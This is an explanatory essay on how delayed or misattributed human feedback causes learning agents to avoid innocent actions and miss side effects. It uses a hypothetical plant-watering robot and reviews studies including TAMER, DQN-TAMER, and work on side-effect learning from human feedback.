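This result depends on several assumptions, and the most important is probably that folding starts with a blank record. If folding had already received eight approvals, its estimate would be +0.57, and five stray disapprovals in a row would be needed to push it below zero. A new robot, or an old one with a new chore, has no earlier approvals to offset a stray disapproval. The example also assumes that the owner comments on the chores only when she finds a leak, and that the credit window is too short to reach the watering.

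Whether she notices every leak matters less. If she notices only half of them, she can still blame a chore tomorrow that she didn't blame today, so she comes to avoid all six chores in about twelve days instead of six.

Avoidance lasts only if the robot has an alternative that isn't penalized. Here that is the dock, because the example assumes that presses don't count while the robot is docked. If they did, the dock's value would soon fall to −0.1 as well, and the robot would go back to its chores, which would then look no worse than resting. A robot that had to do some chore every day would also keep rotating through all six, since the penalties would accumulate on them more or less evenly.

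### Would ordinary exploration be enough?

Designers often have a learner occasionally choose at random so that it doesn't settle too early on the wrong choice. One could object that this already solves the problem. Denrell himself says that the bias disappears in the long run as samples accumulate. Even rodents that keep avoiding a shock for many trials after the shocks have ended eventually stop, according to *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*.

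Vanlooy and colleagues found some evidence for both sides. Their participants drew colored balls from two bags with identical contents. In the first 16 draws, the experimenters showed one bag twelve times and the other four, which led people to think that the bags differed. Participants then chose freely for 84 draws. In the first experiment, with 300 people, one color earned points and the other earned nothing, and free choice alone shrank the false belief until it was no longer statistically detectable.

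In the second experiment, one color cost points. When losses were common, the belief faded again. When only a quarter of draws brought a loss, it hardly changed. People saw a gap of about 9 percentage points between the bags at the start and 7 at the end. By the last draw, choices in both experiments were no longer reliably different from chance, so mainly the belief lasted. Li and colleagues likewise found fewer one-feature rules when small losses were frequent. A household robot that hears a complaint only occasionally looks more like the case in which the belief lasted, if the comparison holds for machines at all.

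Random exploration can also be very slow. If the robot tries a random chore on 5% of days and otherwise docks, it folds towels about once every 120 days.

The larger problem is what happens when it does fold them. In Denrell's model, every new sample is a fair draw from the option's true payoffs. For the robot, a fresh attempt produces a label only if the owner presses a button, and while the saucer still leaks, that press may be another stray disapproval. Suppose she presses "good" on a fraction *a* of the folding days and "bad", because of a leak, on a fraction *d*. With equal weights, the average of the labels then tends toward:

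(*a* − *d*) / (*a* + *d*)

If *a* is 10% and *d* is 20%, the result is −1/3. With more exploration, the robot reaches −1/3 sooner, but the value stays the same. Exploration stops the robot from avoiding towel folding only if approvals during folding outnumber the stray disapprovals.

*The Role of Informative and Ambiguous Feedback in Avoidance Behavior* reports experiments in which participants could skip a question and receive no feedback. Computer models of their choices suggested that many valued "no feedback" much like a reward. On questions where mistakes were punished, this could make skipping less tempting, because a correct answer also brought no feedback. A robot that valued silence this way would quickly resume the chores it had been avoiding, but the silence would also reinforce the overfilling.

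Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, found that young children explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and learned its true structure better, but such exploration can lead to greater losses. The beekeepers lost 10 cents for a sting and earned 2 cents for a harvest, so one sting cancelled the earnings from five harvests. A robot that explores at random will sometimes repeat actions that its owner had good reason to forbid.

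Denrell and March describe a related tradeoff. Slower learning, less precise learning and less reliable memory all weaken the hot stove effect, but they also make the learner persist longer with options that really are poor. Suppose the robot refuses only chores with estimates below −0.05, and every estimate halves each month. After a month, the robot goes back to the towels, but it also goes back to putting wool sweaters in the dryer if the owner once rightly objected to that.

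### Retesting, approval and catching the leak

Retesting supplies the missing evidence by having the robot deliberately return to an avoided chore, ideally with the owner watching and on a day when it hasn't watered the plant. In the six-chore example, one "good" raises folding from −0.1 to +0.01, which is enough for the robot to resume it. Six supervised trials would restore all six chores. Rich and Gureckis's simulation, in which randomly placed feedback left no bias, suggests that a modest number of well-placed tests could help more than a lot of feedback on things the robot already does.

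A clean test is hard to arrange, because yesterday's water may still be seeping and the owner may find it while the robot is folding today's towels. The next leak can also undo the correction, taking folding from +0.01 back to −0.09. And since the robot cannot tell a stray disapproval from a deserved one, it will occasionally ruin a sweater if it retests everything. Asking first ("may I fold these?") avoids that risk but takes up the owner's time, and a robot with thousands of combinations of actions and situations can't ask about them all.

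Approval works best before the first stray penalty arrives, when it builds the cushion that the blank record lacks. Afterward the owner can't press "good" for folding that no longer happens. The beekeeping studies also give a reason for caution about relying on good early experience. When Liu and colleagues arranged for players to meet every kind of safe bee before the first dangerous one, 28.9% still ended in the trap, which was no improvement on the 21.3% who met the bees in random order. (Meeting each kind a couple of times is much less than eight approvals, so the comparison is loose.)

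Watching someone else can lead a learner to retry an action they had given up. In *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025), 32.2% of 174 players were following a one-feature rule after 64 trials. Some of them then watched another player's choices, without seeing the payoffs, and played 64 more trials. Nearly 40% of those who watched someone use the correct rule adopted it. Of those who watched someone make the same mistake they were making, 93.3% were still making it at the end.

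*Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) reports five experiments in which most trapped learners stayed trapped even after a partner had shown them the best rule. Hayes and colleagues report that most earlier remedies, such as giving each bee its own distinguishing features, had failed or had made learning worse. An owner may help her robot by folding a few towels in front of it, but these results don't guarantee that she will, and none of them concerns robots.

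The floor still gets wet. To stop the leaks, the owner has to disapprove of the overfilling itself, most naturally when she sees it happen again. She might walk in while the saucer is overflowing and press "bad" immediately. After six mornings of praise, the robot's estimate for watering is +0.47, so she would have to catch it four times, without praising it in between, to bring the estimate below zero. Even then, the robot may learn to stop watering the plant altogether unless its log distinguishes a full saucer from an overfull one.

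She might also work out the cause without catching the robot. From day 7 it only waters the plant, and new stains still appear. That rules out the towels, the dusting and the other chores more clearly than any single press could, but only after six leaks and after the robot has stopped doing those chores. If she then corrects the watering, the stray disapprovals stop, but the six chores remain at −0.1 until someone brings them back.

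## Experiments in which trainers' feedback arrives late

Researchers have trained real learning programs, unlike the invented robot with the watering can, on late feedback. The delays ranged from a fraction of a second to about four seconds, so none of the experiments reproduces the case of a stain found after ten minutes. They show what happens to a learner when part of its feedback is assigned to the wrong action, and whether trainers behave as the theory predicts.

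### A simulated trainer in a maze

For *DQN-TAMER*, published in 2018, researchers replaced the trainer with a program, so they knew exactly how late each signal was. The agent had to reach a goal in a maze on an 8-by-8 grid. It started five squares away and could move north, east, south or west. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 points for each step.

The simulated trainer approved (+1) any move that brought the agent closer to the goal, measured in squares along the grid, and disapproved (−1) of any other move. It ignored walls, so it disapproved when the agent stepped back to get around one. It sent its signals 0, 1 or 2 steps late, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A designer would not normally know these probabilities, so the researchers built the learning method on the wrong assumption that all three delays were equally likely. They ran every learner 30 times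 and averaged the results after trimming the extremes.

The researchers compared four learners. DQN (deep Q-network), a standard method, learns only from the points. A second learner adds each of the trainer's signals to the points for the move it has just made. Deep TAMER learns only from the trainer and applies each signal to the last few moves. DQN-TAMER, the researchers' own method, estimates future points and the trainer's feedback separately, then picks the move with the highest weighted sum of the two.

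The learner that added the trainer's signals to its points did better than plain DQN when there was no delay. A delay of at most two steps removed that advantage, leaving it about level with plain DQN. DQN-TAMER performed best with irregular feedback, but it differs from that learner both in allowing for delay and in keeping the trainer's signals apart from the points. The researchers did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear how much of DQN-TAMER's advantage comes from allowing for delay.

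Elsewhere in the paper, they write that feedback can have "totally 'negative' effects" on a learner that takes it as immediate. Negative feedback in this sense would leave the learner worse off than having no trainer at all, but in describing the learning curves they call the second learner "comparable" with plain DQN. The maze results support the weaker claim that the delay cancelled the benefit of having a trainer.

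### Correct judgements, wrong lesson

An outright negative effect is possible in principle. The paper doesn't include the following calculation, but it uses the delays from the maze.

Suppose a learner assigns every signal to its most recent move. The 30% of signals that arrive at once are then assigned to the right move, and the other 70% to a later one. If successive moves are unrelated, the misassigned signals favor no move in particular. Good moves still get better labels than bad ones on average, but the gap is only 30% as wide as it would be if every signal arrived at once.

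Now suppose the agent keeps stepping back and forth between two squares, so that good and bad moves alternate. A signal that is one step late always falls on the opposite kind of move, while a signal that is on time or two steps late falls on the right kind. Good moves therefore get 40% approvals and 60% disapprovals, an average of −0.2, and bad moves average +0.2. The trainer has judged every move correctly, yet the labels favor stepping away from the goal. (DQN also takes later rewards into account, so its estimates would not equal these averages.)

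A learner that applies each signal to the last three moves reduces this reversal but doesn't eliminate it, with good moves averaging about −0.07. A learner that treats feedback as immediate misses the intended move 70% of the time. The three-move learner always applies the signal to the intended move, but also applies it to two others.

The window always contains the right move because no delay was longer than the assumed maximum of 2 steps, even though the assumed probabilities for delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps were wrong. A household robot's four-second window would be too short by almost ten minutes. DQN-TAMER's success in the maze doesn't show how it would cope with an error of that kind.

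DQN-TAMER also relies less on its trainer over time. It multiplies the weight of the feedback estimate by 0.9999 at every step, which halves the weight about every 6,900 steps, and eventually only the points determine its actions. This is harmless in the maze because the trainer and the points both reward reaching the goal. It helped when the researchers had the trainer leave after 30 episodes. DQN-TAMER kept improving, while Deep TAMER stagnated.

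For a robot that acts once per second, the feedback would lose half its weight in just under two hours. If the robot earns task reward for folded towels, it would soon resume folding them after a misplaced disapproval. But a correctly placed disapproval of the overfilling would lose its effect just as quickly, because the task reward doesn't depend on stains.

### Trainers who wait for the pins

Human trainers' feedback always arrives a little late, but this did not prevent learning in the first TAMER experiments. Knox and Stone had 19 people train agents on Mountain Car, where each key press applied to about three actions. On average, these agents did better over the first five episodes than two conventional learners, though one of those learners had caught up by the end. Knox and Stone did not report results without the credit assigner, which corrects for the delay, so the experiment doesn't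 show how much that correction helped.

The bowling experiment by Warnell and colleagues comes closer to the saucer case, because the trainers waited for a result. In Atari Bowling, the agent moves a character up or down, releases the ball, and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. Warnell and colleagues noticed that trainers tended to withhold feedback until they saw how many pins fell, so it typically came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. People can respond in well under a second, so most of that time was presumably onset delay, while the ball was still rolling. The agent took about 20 actions per second, which put 40 to 80 actions between the throw or spin and the feedback.

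TAMER was based on the premise that an attentive trainer foresees the consequences of an action and judges it at once. The bowling trainers sat in front of the game with nothing else to do, and they had each played two full games and practiced giving feedback for ten minutes. They still waited to give feedback, perhaps because it is hard to tell from a throw how many pins will fall. An owner watching her robot fill a saucer may find it equally hard to tell whether the water will stay in.

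Warnell and colleagues then compared two assumptions about delay. Nine people trained agents that used a uniform distribution up to 4 seconds, and eight people trained agents that used the gamma distribution Knox and Stone had suggested. The agents with the uniform distribution learned better. Warnell and colleagues think this is probably because the uniform distribution gave more weight to the throws and spins.

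If the gamma distribution has its usual shape of 2 and scale of 0.28 seconds, it puts only about 0.6% of its probability on delays of 2 to 4 seconds, compared with about 53% for the uniform distribution. It puts 87% on the last second before the signal, when the ball had usually reached the pins and no button could change the score, so most of the blame for a bad throw fell on whatever innocent action the agent was taking then.

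In Deep TAMER, the estimate for a throw with a tiny weight would still eventually reach the full label, because the weight affects only how fast the estimate moves. But each trainer had just 15 minutes, which may not have been long enough.

The study used only 17 trainers and one game, so it can't establish which distribution is better in general. The paper is also inconsistent about where the uniform distribution begins. The description of the method gives 0.2 seconds, but the comparison and its graph's caption give 0.28. The difference is shorter than two of the agent's actions, so it could hardly matter for feedback that came at least 2 seconds late.

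Even with the better distribution, each signal covered about 75 actions, nearly all of them irrelevant to the score. The agents still learned to bowl, and six of the nine outplayed their trainers. Repetition is probably one reason, since trainers gave on the order of 1,000 signals in a session. Another may be that mistaken blame does very little harm in this game. Once the ball is spinning, the agent's buttons do nothing, so an agent that has learned to avoid pressing "up" at that point doesn't lose any pins. A similar mistake would do more harm in a household robot, which would leave towels unfolded if it learned to avoid folding.

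### How late trainers are with buttons, voices and faces

Researchers rarely report how late their own trainers were, and the 2 to 4 seconds in the bowling experiment is an exception. In TAMER experiments, researchers have assumed most of the delays. Knox and Stone took their minimum of 0.2 seconds from a psychologist's study of how quickly people respond in visual search tasks, rather than timing their own trainers.

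In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024) used spoken feedback with 14 pairs of participants. One member of each pair, the teacher, saw a robot on a grid and had to help it carry a nut to a squirrel without hitting any of three bombs, using only the words "yes" and "no". She thought she was teaching a program, but the other participant was steering the robot, hearing her voice and seeing only an empty grid. The robot moved every 1.25 seconds, partly to allow for network delays.

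Knierim and colleagues later trained TAMER on four of the recorded sessions. They spread the credit for each word over the last three steps using the gamma distribution from Knox and Stone, which puts about 94% of the credit on the last 1.25 seconds. They do not report how long the teachers took to react. If the teachers waited to see where the robot was heading, as the bowling trainers waited for the pins, this distribution would have credited many of their words to the wrong step.

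Speech carries information that a button press lacks. For 13 of the 14 teachers, "yes" and "no" differed significantly in loudness and energy, and "no" was stronger. Adding pitch, loudness and energy to the feedback improved the learned behavior for three of the four teachers in the TAMER test. A robot may be able to infer from a loud "no" that its owner is very annoyed, but not that the cause happened ten minutes ago.

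Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, filmed visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam as they trained a Super Mario character by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The researchers kept the data from 498 of the 561 participants, who were aged 6 to 72. They then built a model to predict which key a trainer had pressed, using video from one second before the press to one second after. Its accuracy ranged from 66% to 78%, depending on what the trainers had been told and whether they were competing.

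The two-second window can't show whether trainers react sooner with their faces than with their fingers, because Li and colleagues chose it for other reasons. Most expressions of felt emotion last between half a second and 4 seconds, and the differences between their groups were largest with a two-second window. In any case, a trainer can't show displeasure at a stain before seeing it.

Reading feedback from faces also introduces errors that buttons don't. Li and colleagues point out that a person may smile for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the owner frowns at a text message while the robot is folding towels, the robot could record a penalty that none of its actions caused.

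Such errors may do little harm if they are random. *DQN-TAMER* also reports an experiment in which a camera read the trainer's facial expressions as feedback for a small robot car in a real maze. The software mistook approval for disapproval, or the reverse, about 15% of the time, but the car still learned well. Random reversals at that rate shrink the average label from 1 to 0.7 without changing its sign. A fixed delay can change the sign, as in the example of the agent stepping back and forth.

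| Study | Signal | Delay or window | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DQN-TAMER*, maze | Simulated | 0 to 2 steps | Set by the researchers |
| Knox and Stone, Mountain Car | Key press | 0.2 to 0.6 s | Assumed |
| Warnell and colleagues | Live human feedback | Typically 2 to 4 s | Observed in trainers |
| Knierim and colleagues | "Yes" or "no" | Last three steps of 1.25 s | Assumed |
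| Li and colleagues | Face, around a key press | 1 s before to 1 s after | Chosen for the video analysis |

The Mario study also contains a rough test of credit weights. Li and colleagues replayed the recorded sessions to new agents, labeling each action either with the sum of the credit it received from nearby key presses or with that sum reduced to a plus or minus. Both groups of agents quickly learned to run to the right, and both got worse when the trainers moved on to subtler behavior, such as picking up mushrooms, which earns no points. Only the agents trained on the full sums recovered.

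This suggests that it helps to weight each action by how likely the signal is to be about it, instead of applying the full signal to every action in the window. But the weights also reflected how many times the trainer had pressed, so better handling of delay may not account for all of the improvement.

### Feedback on actions not yet taken

All of these rules apply a signal to earlier actions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found that people often use signals to refer to something still to come. Their 18 participants taught Sophie, a character in a simulated kitchen, to bake a cake. They sent positive or negative messages by dragging the mouse up or down, and could click on an object to show what a message was about. The instructions called these messages feedback. The learning program ignored the clicks and treated every message as an ordinary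 reward, but the researchers recorded the clicks to find out what people meant.

People commenting on what Sophie had just done would have clicked on the last object she used, but eight people did so for fewer than half of their object messages. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie could not have done anything praiseworthy with these objects, so Thomaz and colleagues read the rewards as hints to pick them up. Many participants confirmed in interviews that they had used object messages to point out what Sophie should or should not use next.

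Knierim and colleagues saw the same habit in a second study, in which one person played three Atari games for ten minutes each while saying "yes" and "no" as feedback for a learning program. The speaker sometimes reacted to what had just happened and sometimes anticipated what was about to happen. With only one speaker, the study is just an illustration, but it shows that the habit is not limited to mouse messages in a kitchen game.

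Disapproval given in advance can also be misattributed to an innocent action. Suppose the household robot has just folded a towel and is rolling toward the dryer with a wool sweater. The owner anticipates the mistake and presses "bad". A rule that assigns feedback only to earlier actions penalizes the towel folding. Deep TAMER, for instance, gives zero weight to any action that begins after the signal. A wider credit window wouldn't help, because it would only add older actions.

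Thomaz and colleagues planned two relevant changes to the game. The first was a separate mouse button for guidance, so that the program would no longer have to infer whether a message was about the past or the future. The second was to have Sophie respond to a negative message by undoing her last action where possible. They hoped this would make Sophie more responsive, but it could also expose misattribution. If a robot's owner presses "bad" because of a stain and the robot promptly unfolds a towel, the owner can see that it has linked her disapproval to the wrong action.

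### How much approval trainers give

The damage from a stray disapproval depends on how many approvals an innocent action already has, so how often people praise matters. In the kitchen game, 69.8% of the average participant's rewards were positive. Most people gave more praise than disapproval even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may want to encourage the learner, or may stop sending negative messages because she seems to ignore them. The teachers in the voice study also said "yes" significantly more often than "no" overall, although only five of the 14 individually showed a clear difference.

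The Mario trainers were less positive. Of the roughly 207,000 key presses that Li and colleagues used for their model, 52% were positive. The amount of their feedback rose early in the session and then fell steeply, whereas in the kitchen game it increased through the first three quarters of training, until some people were sending about one message per action.

If household owners behave like the Mario trainers, a new robot may get many approvals for the chores it does in its first days. A chore it learns a year later could have hardly any approvals when a disapproval meant for an earlier action is first attributed to it.

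### Taking over too late

More recently, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined late takeovers, which resemble the saucer example more closely. The delay before a takeover depends on how soon the trouble becomes visible and on whether the supervisor waits, as the bowling trainers did, so a designer can't look it up in a table of reaction times.

A takeover also has two advantages over a button press. It usually comes while the trouble is still going on, and the person then demonstrates what the agent should have done. An owner who finds a stain ten minutes after the robot stopped pouring has neither advantage. The robot is now folding towels, so if she takes over its arms, she will demonstrate how to fold towels rather than how to pour.

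### What a good score can hide

The longest delay in these experiments is about 4 seconds in real time, or two steps in the maze. The delay in the saucer example is ten minutes, 150 times as long as those 4 seconds. In bowling, the bad throw and the falling pins belong to the same activity, so misplaced disapproval still falls on an action in bowling. A ten-minute delay allows a different kind of error, because the robot may have started a chore unrelated to plants, and the disapproval can then discourage that chore.

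The experiments also measure success mainly by task performance, such as how fast the agent gets through the maze, how many pins it knocks down or how far Mario runs. Side effects are by definition not part of the task objective, so a robot could flood the floor every time it waters the plants and still score perfectly. A score can also miss the other error, as when the bowling agent avoids a button that no longer does anything. Seventeen of the 18 participants taught Sophie to bake, even though many had sent her messages that the program could not interpret as intended.

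Researchers could measure misattribution by counting the disapprovals that are attributed to innocent actions, but they rarely do. This would be easiest with a simulated trainer, because the program that sends each signal can also log which move the signal is about. In a maze like the one in *DQN-TAMER*, they could lengthen the delay from 2 steps to 600, give the agent other tasks during the delay, and record which action each disapproval is attributed to. They could then check whether the agent still performs the tasks it was wrongly penalized for, and whether it still makes the move that the trainer objected to.

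## Studies that teach agents about side effects through human feedback

Researchers who study side effects measure the harm itself, which the experiments on late feedback did not, but they mostly leave out the delay between an agent's action and the person seeing its effect. Some assume that the person sees each effect as soon as the agent acts, and others have the person judge a whole run once it is over.

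### Side effects that appear at once

Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) define a side effect as an event that happens with some probability when an agent follows a particular *trajectory*, or sequence of states and actions. In a *Markovian* side effect, the trajectory is a single action in a single state, and an observer can see the effect immediately afterward. (In this field, "Markovian" generally means that only the present state and action matter, not the earlier history.) The paper's method for learning from feedback covers only Markovian side effects.

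The saucer meets half of this definition, because a single action causes the stain. But nobody can see the stain right after that action, so the method doesn't apply.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks on 15-by-15 grids. In one, the agent pushed a box to a goal as fast as possible, and pushing it over certain surfaces did damage. In the other, it drove to a goal and splashed water if it crossed puddles at high speed. A mild side effect carried a penalty of 5 and a severe one, such as splashing a pedestrian, a penalty of 10. An oracle, standing in for a person, judged up to 7,000 randomly chosen actions. With 500 answers from a strict oracle, which disapproved of mild side effects as well as severe ones, the agent caused significantly less harm.

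*Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) gives more exact figures for strict approval, which it used as a baseline. With budgets of 2,000 to 7,000 answers, the average penalty in box pushing was 0.76, far less than the penalty for one mild side effect. In driving, the average penalty was 8.24 with budgets of 4,000 to 7,000 answers.

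Approval works only if the agent's records distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. In the box-pushing task, the agent predicted penalties from whether it was pushing the box and what type of surface was underneath. When the researchers hid the surface type, pushing the box could draw approval in one place and disapproval in another, and the agent learned less well. A household robot would have the same trouble with pouring if its log omitted the water level in the saucer.

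The paper also covers corrections, in which a person watches the agent, stops it when it does something unacceptable, and specifies an acceptable action. The agent assumes that every other action in that state is unacceptable, and that any action the person didn't interrupt was fine. This format needed few samples, presumably because the agent draws so many conclusions from each intervention. Those conclusions would be wrong when a stain appears late. The owner doesn't interrupt the pouring, so the robot records it as acceptable. If she interrupts at second 601, the robot records towel folding as unacceptable, along with every other action it could have taken then except the one she specifies.

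Demonstrations could handle delay better. The person performs the task, and wherever her action differs from the agent's, the agent assumes that its own choice causes a side effect. If the owner stops watering the plant earlier than the robot does, the robot can identify its extra pouring as the problem without knowing when the stain appeared. But it would also penalize its way of folding towels if she folds them differently. In the experiments, more demonstrations did not always reduce the harm, partly because the agent learned nothing about states that the demonstrator never visited.

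Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge the timing problem. They write at the end of the 2022 paper that people are slow to respond, and they warn in their survey that feedback may be delayed, biased or both. Yet the survey classifies side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and frequency, and none of them is how soon the effect appears.

### Questions that name an action

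Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) explicitly assume in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* that feedback is "immediate and accurate, when available". They also define side effects as immediate. Their robot chooses where to ask for feedback by grouping similar states and asking more often in groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It chooses a format based on how informative each one has been, how likely the person is to respond to it and how much effort it requires from them.

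Their approval queries, like those in the 2022 method, name a state and an action. Suppose the household robot asks, "May I pour until the can is empty?" The owner can take a minute to answer, and her "no" will still count against the pouring. But to say "no", she has to foresee that the saucer will overflow. The bowling trainers, who waited to see how many pins fell, would have found such a question hard to answer.

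A mistaken "yes" could also go uncorrected, because the agent in the 2022 method never asks about the same action in the same state twice. If the owner approves the pouring and discovers the stain ten minutes later, the robot has already recorded a penalty of zero and won't ask about it again.

Anand and Saisubramanian compared the formats in simulation. The tasks included crossing a city without damaging grass, reaching a goal without breaking vases, and pushing a box around hazard zones.

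| Format | What the robot concludes | Result when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The named action is acceptable or not | Reduced harm, but needed more samples |
| Corrections | All actions except the correction are unacceptable | Reduced harm with the fewest samples |
| Demonstration | Its own action is unacceptable where it differs | Less effective |
| Ranking of two actions | The action not chosen is unacceptable | Less effective |

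Approval worked about as well when the person also said how severe each disapproved side effect was. Approval and ranking both worked considerably better when combined with corrections. Demonstrations helped more before corrections in the box task and after corrections in the vase task. A program supplied all this feedback. The researchers used recordings of human players for a fourth task, an Atari game, and left user studies to future work.

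Some of these formats can penalize an innocent action even when feedback is immediate. When both actions in a ranking query are safe, the simulated person picks one at random, and the robot treats the other as unacceptable. The gaze format, which the researchers used for the Atari game, is riskier in the saucer example. The robot compares the outcome of its action with where the person is looking, and labels the action unacceptable if the two don't match. If the owner stared at a stain while the robot folded towels, the robot would label the folding unacceptable.

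### One label for a whole drive

For some side effects, a query cannot single out one responsible action. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that speeds through puddles. Its passenger may tolerate this occasionally but not all the time. The harm is *non-Markovian* because it depends on a sequence of actions, and the car does not count the puddles it has crossed.

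In the study's test version, speeding through puddles with nobody nearby is a mild side effect if it takes up more than 25% of the route. On a ten-step route, one such crossing is harmless and three are a mild side effect, although the third crossing is no worse than the first. Speeding through a puddle near pedestrians is always severe. At the end of the drive, the car receives one label for the whole trajectory, either "no side effect", "mild" or "severe".

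Srivastava and colleagues predict that label with a *finite state controller*, a small machine with a fixed number of nodes that serve as its memory. A function written by the designer reduces each step of the drive to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether there was a puddle, whether pedestrians were near it and whether the car was going fast. The controller then moves from its current node to another, with probabilities that depend on those facts. One node might come to represent "has sped through two puddles so far". The controller outputs a category only when the drive ends.

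The training data contain only the drives and their final labels, not the nodes the controller should have passed through. The researchers therefore fit the controller by expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for problems with hidden steps. It starts with a guess at the probabilities and uses it to estimate which paths through the nodes are likely for each labeled drive. It then re-estimates the probabilities from those paths and repeats. Finally, a planner searches for a policy that keeps the predicted frequency of side effects below a limit without performing much worse on the task.

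The second test domain was box pushing, where dirtying up to 25% of a rug counted as a mild side effect and dirtying more counted as severe. The agent could avoid the damage by wrapping the box, which carried a penalty of 5. After training on 75 labeled trajectories, a controller with four nodes correctly classified 67% of 305 new ones, and one with eight nodes correctly classified 91.4%. For driving, the researchers used 300 labeled trajectories, and accuracy rose from 67% with four nodes to 89.3% with seven.

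An agent that ignored side effects caused severe damage in 95% of 10,000 simulated box-pushing runs and in every driving run. With the controller, and allowed to lose up to 20% of its task performance, it caused no severe damage in either domain. When the limit was 15%, it still caused none in driving but found no acceptable plan for box pushing. An agent that learned from approvals still caused severe damage in at least 94% of runs in both domains.

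The last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the approval-based planner also failed when the researchers gave it a perfect model of single-action side effects. That planner divides its permitted loss among states. In a small example with a total allowance of 5, it could allow a loss of only (1 − 0.99) × 5 = 0.05 in any one state, so it could never wrap the box, even though the loss from wrapping was exactly 5 and so within the total allowance. The results show that the controller and its planner work, but they don't show that trajectory labels teach an agent more than approvals do.

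A controller like this could help with the saucer, because the label doesn't depend on knowing when the harm occurred. But the designer would need to include the water level among the yes-or-no facts, and designers tend to overlook side effects. Srivastava and colleagues also leave the handling of label errors to future work.

### Changing every action or only a few

Even an accurate label for a whole run does not identify which actions the agent should change. Low, Kumar and Sanner compared two methods for identifying them, both of which rely on a neural network that predicts side effects.

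The simpler method makes every action in a bad run less likely, much as if all were equally to blame. Low and colleagues warn that this can lead to "over-correction" when only a small part of the run was responsible. Their targeted method calculates how the predicted harm would change if each action were slightly different and adjusts the policy accordingly, so actions with little effect on the prediction stay almost the same. This requires a model of how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

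| Method | Average penalty, box pushing | Average penalty, driving |
|---|---|---|
| Change every action in a bad run | 59.00 | 5.10 |
| Strict approval | 0.76 | 8.24 |
| Targeted changes | 0.30 | 2.97 |

In these two tests the network learned from labels on single actions, so it could locate the harm quite precisely. The score of 59.00 therefore resulted from how the agent used the labels. In box pushing, only the steps taken while the agent held the box could do damage, but the simpler method also discouraged the steps that led up to them.

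The researchers used true trajectory labels in two further tasks. In the first, an agent had to avoid spending two or more steps in a dirty zone. The targeted method almost always met its goal of 95% harmless runs, and the simpler method never did. In the second, the agent heated a building where, unknown to the designer, one room held servers and couldn't safely stay above 21°C for more than one step at a time. The targeted method met the same goal in most training runs, but the simpler method didn't settle on a usable policy.

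For each of these tasks, the network learned from close to 200,000 labeled trajectories, while Srivastava and colleagues used 75 for box pushing. An owner who labeled one trajectory a day would need two and a half months to label 75 and almost 550 years to label 200,000.

### Four mornings with the robot

An agent can use trajectory labels to clear an innocent action by comparing harmful runs with clean ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) defines a trajectory as safe only if every segment within it is safe, so a safe label applies to everything in that run. Suppose an owner labels four mornings, finding every stain before she labels and mopping it up before the next day. The agent can then clear any action it took on a morning she labeled safe.

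| Morning | What the robot does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overfills the saucer, folds towels | Stain |
| 2 | Overfills the saucer, folds towels, dusts | Stain |
| 3 | Folds towels, dusts | Clean |
| 4 | Waters without spilling, dusts | Clean |

Morning 3 was clean, so towel folding and dusting must both be harmless, even though towel folding also took place on both stained mornings. That leaves the overfilling as the only possible cause of the stains on mornings 1 and 2.

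The comparison fails if the robot doesn't fold towels on morning 3, because folding then always coincides with overfilling. It also fails if the cause is a combination of actions. Watering the plant only at eight or only at nine is harmless, but doing both might flood the saucer. A rule that judges actions one at a time would clear both waterings and miss the cause, because each also occurs on clean mornings. The comparison also fails if the robot overfills the saucer every morning, because there is then no clean run to compare against.

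### Copying the label to every moment

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator watches a trajectory split into segments and labels a segment unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe. The probability that a segment is safe is then the product of the probabilities that each moment in it is safe. This product shrinks rapidly as segments get longer, which makes training unstable. If a robot estimates that each of 600 steps is 99% likely to be safe, the product is only about 0.24%.

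The researchers therefore replace the product with a simpler rule that copies each segment's label to every state in it. The best estimate under this rule is a proportion:

estimated safety of a state = appearances in safe segments / all its appearances

The method treats a state as unsafe if this proportion is below one half. With each of the four mornings as one segment, overfilling scores 0 and dusting scores 2/3, so the method classifies both correctly. Towel folding scores 1/3 because it occurred on two stained mornings and one clean one, so the robot judges it unsafe. The product rule would have judged it safe. With copied labels, the robot needs another clean morning with towel folding, which would raise the score to 1/2.

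Chirra and colleagues prove that the method misjudges any safe state that appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. They expect more data or shorter segments to reduce the error, but their guarantee that it disappears covers only segments that are one step long. The evaluator then has to judge each step separately, which the owner of the stained floor can't do.

The robot may also never get the data that would correct its mistake. If it avoids towels, it produces no examples of mornings with towels when nothing went wrong. To save the evaluator's time, the method also shows her only trajectories with enough states she hasn't labeled before, so the robot has no reason to ask again about a familiar chore it has misjudged.

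The researchers accept the error because it makes the agent more cautious. If the feedback covers every state, the estimated cost of a policy is never lower than its true cost, so an agent that stays within the limit by its own estimate also stays within the true limit. However, the agent also avoids some actions unnecessarily. In a simulated task that restricts where a car may go, it earned an average return of 9.37, compared with 14.34 for a method that knew the true costs. (The second figure is the best of several runs, so the real gap is probably smaller.) Raising the cost limit by a fixed amount improved the agent's performance, but nobody can calculate the right amount in advance, and too large an increase removes the guarantee.

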